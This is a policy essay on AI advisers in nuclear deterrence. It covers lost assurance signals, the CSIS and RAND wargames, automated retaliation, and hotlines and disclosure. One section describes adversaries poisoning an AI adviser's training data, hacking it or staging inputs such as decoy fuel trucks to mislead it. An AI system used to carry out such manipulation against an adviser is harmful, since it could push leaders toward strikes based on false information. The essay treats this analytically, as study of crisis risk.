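A signal has to pass four steps. The adviser's sensors or data sources must detect it, the software must classify it correctly, staff must keep it in their summary, and the leader must believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that a military threat has a 95% chance of passing each step and an assurance has an 80% chance. The threat then passes all four 81% of the time and the assurance 41%. If the two outcomes are independent, the leader believes the threat but not the assurance in 48% of crises.

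In the earlier example of missiles moved closer to the border, the leader attacked because W had fallen from −20 to −80, below the −70 expected from attacking. An assurance that the missiles were defensive could have prevented the attack, but only if it reached the leader. The leader could mostly disbelieve it and still decide to wait, because waiting is the better choice if the assurance has more than a one-in-six chance of being sincere.

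Assurances and restraint are easy to lose, while military activity is easy to overread:

| Signal | What the sender means | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private message through a diplomat | We won't attack if you hold back | Nobody enters it in the data the software analyses |
| Bombers stay at their bases | We aren't preparing to strike | The software reports movements, and there are none |
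| One exercise goes ahead and another doesn't | We are firm but willing to talk | The summary mentions only the exercise that went ahead |
| Extra surveillance flights | We are watching for an attack | The software labels them a search for targets |
| Troops move to an ally's border | We will defend our ally | The software labels them an invasion force |

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. This was a prediction, not a result of their wargame. Language models have improved greatly since then and can interpret a diplomat's letter well enough. Secrecy may be the harder problem, because an AI adviser is unlikely to have access to a message that only three officials have seen.

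Restraint is hard to report because it consists of things that didn't happen. When American officers chose not to respond to the Soviet alert in 1983, software that tracked only movements would not have shown Moscow their restraint. Developers could partly fix this by having the software list the steps a government planning an attack would normally have taken by that stage and show which are missing.

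In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) argues that time pressure will filter out subtle signals. He also thinks machines will make it harder for a government to show that it is determined but will hold fire for now. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, but the table suggests he could be right because satellites can detect determination but often can't detect a willingness to hold fire.

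AI can also obscure why a government sent a signal. In The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*, Nishank Motwani imagines American software that interprets Chinese exercises as preparation for an attack on Taiwan and recommends sending aircraft carriers. Washington sends them, but Chinese leaders can't tell whether the exercises prompted the deployment, so they don't know that ending the exercises might end it.

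### The CSIS crisis games

In early 2023, researchers at CSIS ran two tabletop exercises to study how people try to deter a rival that uses AI (*Algorithmic Stability*). The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a rival nuclear power.

The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them briefings that differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple then escalated according to a script, whatever the players did.

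| Round | Purple's scripted move | What each player chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A crisis with Orange | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses |
| 2 | Missile strikes on an Orange airfield and naval base, which also killed four Green advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple's military network to attack |
| 3 | Widespread conventional strikes on Orange and Green, including Green's early-warning radars, and a nuclear threat | The same choices as in round 2 |

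In round 1, the two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or how severe those responses were. No player relied on only one kind of response, such as military action.

CSIS reports that players who knew little about Purple's AI reached out to Purple diplomatically more often, to reduce their uncertainty. This finding seems to come from the players' discussions, and their recorded choices don't clearly support it. The uninformed group chose the mildest responses, mostly diplomatic and intelligence measures, 4 times, compared with 10 times for the informed group. The uninformed group chose responses at the third of six severity levels 23 times, compared with 14 times for the informed group. These choices could still fit CSIS's finding if the uninformed players preferred more forceful kinds of diplomacy.

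Both groups also wanted extra surveillance of the region and worried about how Purple would react. Informed players feared that Purple's warning software might misclassify a show of resolve as deliberate escalation, although they thought it would have enough data on routine surveillance not to predict war. Uninformed players feared that Purple would deploy forces to avoid looking weaker. Both groups decided that the information was worth the risk.

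Informed players leaned towards attacking Purple's decision-making systems, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. They were warier of hitting data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications, although CSIS also lists data processing among their preferred targets. Uninformed players leaned towards attacking weapons, because they couldn't judge what an attack on Purple's decision-making would achieve. The differences between the groups in targeting and in how much nuclear risk they saw were not statistically significant.

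The groups differed significantly only in round 3, when the uninformed group chose harsher conventional responses. Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", while informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

With only 29 players, the null results can't rule out sizeable effects. If 40% of informed players and 60% of uninformed players would really choose a certain response, an experiment this size would find a significant difference less than one time in five. It could reliably detect only a gap as wide as 25% against 75%. The players also talked within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several choices.

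The significant result also calls for caution because CSIS reports six main comparisons. Even if knowledge of Purple's AI affected none of them, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

No player had an AI adviser, so the game tested beliefs about a rival's AI, not the effect of advice from one's own. The game also lacked a group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS suggests adding. Because Purple's script ignored the players' signals, the results can't show which signals would have worked. They do provide evidence about the side making the threat, which may act more harshly when it doesn't know how the other side's AI works.

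### Automating the threat

A government that worries about being misread or disbelieved could try to remove the doubt by automating its threat. Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate by itself. Johnson explains that the more automatic the box is, the less reason an enemy has to test its owner's nerve. The Soviet Union built a similar system called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it couldn't reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a bunker.

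A human leader who keeps the choice has to decide whether to carry out a threat after the opponent has defied it. By then, launching nuclear weapons may be suicidal, and an opponent who expects the leader to see this may not believe the threat. The consequences don't affect a machine's decision unless someone programs it to take them into account. A human leader, though, can accept an explanation, recognise a false alarm or settle for a partial concession. A leader with an AI adviser keeps these options, even if the adviser recommends retaliation.

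In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warned that a country could use automated threats offensively. Their evidence comes from three experiments reported in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and would launch a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. In one version, Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

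| Effect of automating the threat | 800 British adults | About 1,060 British adults | 117 British MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12 points | Up | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant difference | Down 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

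The MPs are closer to heads of government than the participants in most experiments on AI and war, but their answers are hard to explain. Automation made them less willing to defy Russia without changing their average estimate of r. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of that estimate when a computer was in charge. The MPs may instead have thought that backing down from such an unusual threat would be easier to justify to voters, which would raise W. Each MP also saw both versions, so the contrast could have influenced some answers, although the researchers varied the order.

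In the first public experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 points if NATO defied Russia, but it also raised the perceived chance of an accidental strike by about 13 points if NATO obeyed. This suggests a weakness in automated threats, because NATO has no additional reason to obey if both choices become more dangerous by the same amount. Participants still became less willing to defy Russia, perhaps because they assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down. Lonergan similarly argues that autonomy could make threats more credible but undermine reassurance if an opponent doubts that anyone can call the machine off.

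The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, so they didn't have to judge whether it was real. A real leader's adviser would have to find evidence of how an opponent had configured secret software. Players in the RAND wargame changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, but a satellite can't photograph that change. A government could demonstrate its system, but a convincing demonstration might also show an opponent how to defeat it.

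### Different ideas of deterrence

Two governments may interpret the same military move differently. Zatsepina explains that the Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". It includes acting early to limit an opponent, whereas the English word emphasises the threat of a response. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also calls for keeping opponents uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation, while Western governments generally prefer transparency.

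Suppose Russia jams some satellites during a crisis to warn NATO against going further. American software that treats any hostile action as a failure of deterrence could report that a war has started, and the American leader would then underestimate the value of waiting. If Russian software is designed to look for active warnings, it could classify NATO's restraint as a sign that NATO doesn't care enough to fight. This would lead the Russian leader to underestimate the chance of retaliation.

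Zatsepina argues that AI will amplify such misreadings, but she makes no claims about how Russia's nuclear systems use AI. Human analysts already make the same mistake. She cites research on Western experts who assume that Russian strategists think as they do. AI could also help if staff asked it to interpret each move under both governments' doctrines. Agencies could test whether the choice of doctrine matters by giving a model the same crisis several times with different doctrines in its instructions, then comparing its estimates of how likely an attack is.

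### Feeding the adviser false data

Russian military theory also includes "reflexive control", shaping what opponents perceive so that their own reasoning leads them to the choice Russia wants. A leader's AI adviser gives an adversary another way to do this. Many of the experts RAND consulted for a 2018 report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable system by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes one result they feared, in which commanders order strikes on the advice of an AI assistant that someone has fed false information.

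An opponent might be able to mislead an AI adviser without tampering with its software. If the opponent knew that the adviser treated fuel trucks near missile bases as a sign of attack, it could send trucks there to bluff, or keep them away before a real attack.

Some deception supports deterrence. Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles that never miss and the defender has 50 mobile launchers. If the attacker's AI can find every launcher, a first strike can destroy them all. If the defender adds 200 decoys that the AI can't distinguish from launchers, the same strike will destroy 20 launchers on average and leave 30 to retaliate. According to Lonergan, Geist has argued that AI could preserve nuclear deterrence by making deception more effective. ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a later RAND report on "fog of war machines", AI systems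 that would coordinate swarms of decoys.

But deception also makes honest signals harder to believe. If a government that often uses decoys really does pull its launchers back, its opponent has good reason to suspect a trick. Informed players in the CSIS game discussed confusing the software that helped Purple's leaders understand the crisis, while also trying to show those leaders a way out. Interfering with the software might also have kept the leaders from seeing that way out.

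### Direct lines, disclosure and working radars

A direct line between leaders bypasses sensors, software and staff summaries, so it is a good way to send assurances, which tend to get lost in those steps. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, quoting both governments). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

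The incident channel was still only a concept in late September, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Huxiu. The two sides had not agreed on who would decide what counts as a serious threat to national security. The commentary suggests that the false report about the Chinese ship prompted the agreement, but acknowledges that neither government has made that connection. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before they face an emergency.

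A call can't make a leader believe an assurance, since a government planning a surprise attack would say the same thing. American officers could have asked Beijing about the ship's cargo, but Beijing would probably have denied the report whether or not it was true. A hotline might have been more useful after a mistaken boarding, to explain the error and prevent retaliation. It also helps less if the leader hangs up and asks the AI adviser whether the caller was lying. Still, assurances don't always need much trust, as the one-in-six example shows.

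With disclosure, an opponent would know how a government's AI is likely to interpret the opponent's signals. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. It would create a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. He also suggests possible agreements on keeping people involved in early warning.

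In the third round of the CSIS game, players who were told about Purple's AI responded less harshly, which is weak evidence for disclosure. But CSIS describes Purple's AI in that group's briefing as "known and balanced", so the players may have been calmer because they learned that their rival was not ahead. A government that revealed a large lead might frighten its opponent instead. Detailed disclosure would also help an opponent deceive the AI. Governments could limit this risk by explaining their procedures, such as whether a person checks the original sensor data, while keeping the software and its alert thresholds secret.

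The nine nuclear-armed states have shown little interest in outside demands of this kind. In December 2026, 75 countries called on them to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). Some measures don't depend on a rival's agreement. Expert participants in a wargame described by Breaking Defense thought the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels and drones even if China refused to. A government could likewise explain its own procedures without waiting for an opponent to do so, although it would get no information in return.

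CSIS also recommends norms on attacks against the systems a nuclear rival uses to process information and make decisions. There is a strong case for including warning radars and satellites. Destroying a second warning system would remove the chance to correct a false alarm, and the attack itself would look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Some CSIS players similarly worried that cutting communications could leave Purple's AI giving advice based on outdated information.

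Such a norm would be hard to keep in wartime because the same satellites and networks can also direct conventional attacks. A country that spared them would suffer more losses, and its enemy could exploit the rule by running more of its conventional operations on protected systems. Governments could start with radars and satellites that mainly serve nuclear warning. Horowitz expects countries to be less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces if they are confident those forces would survive a first strike. If he is right, threatening an opponent's ability to retaliate could give the opponent a reason to automate its response.
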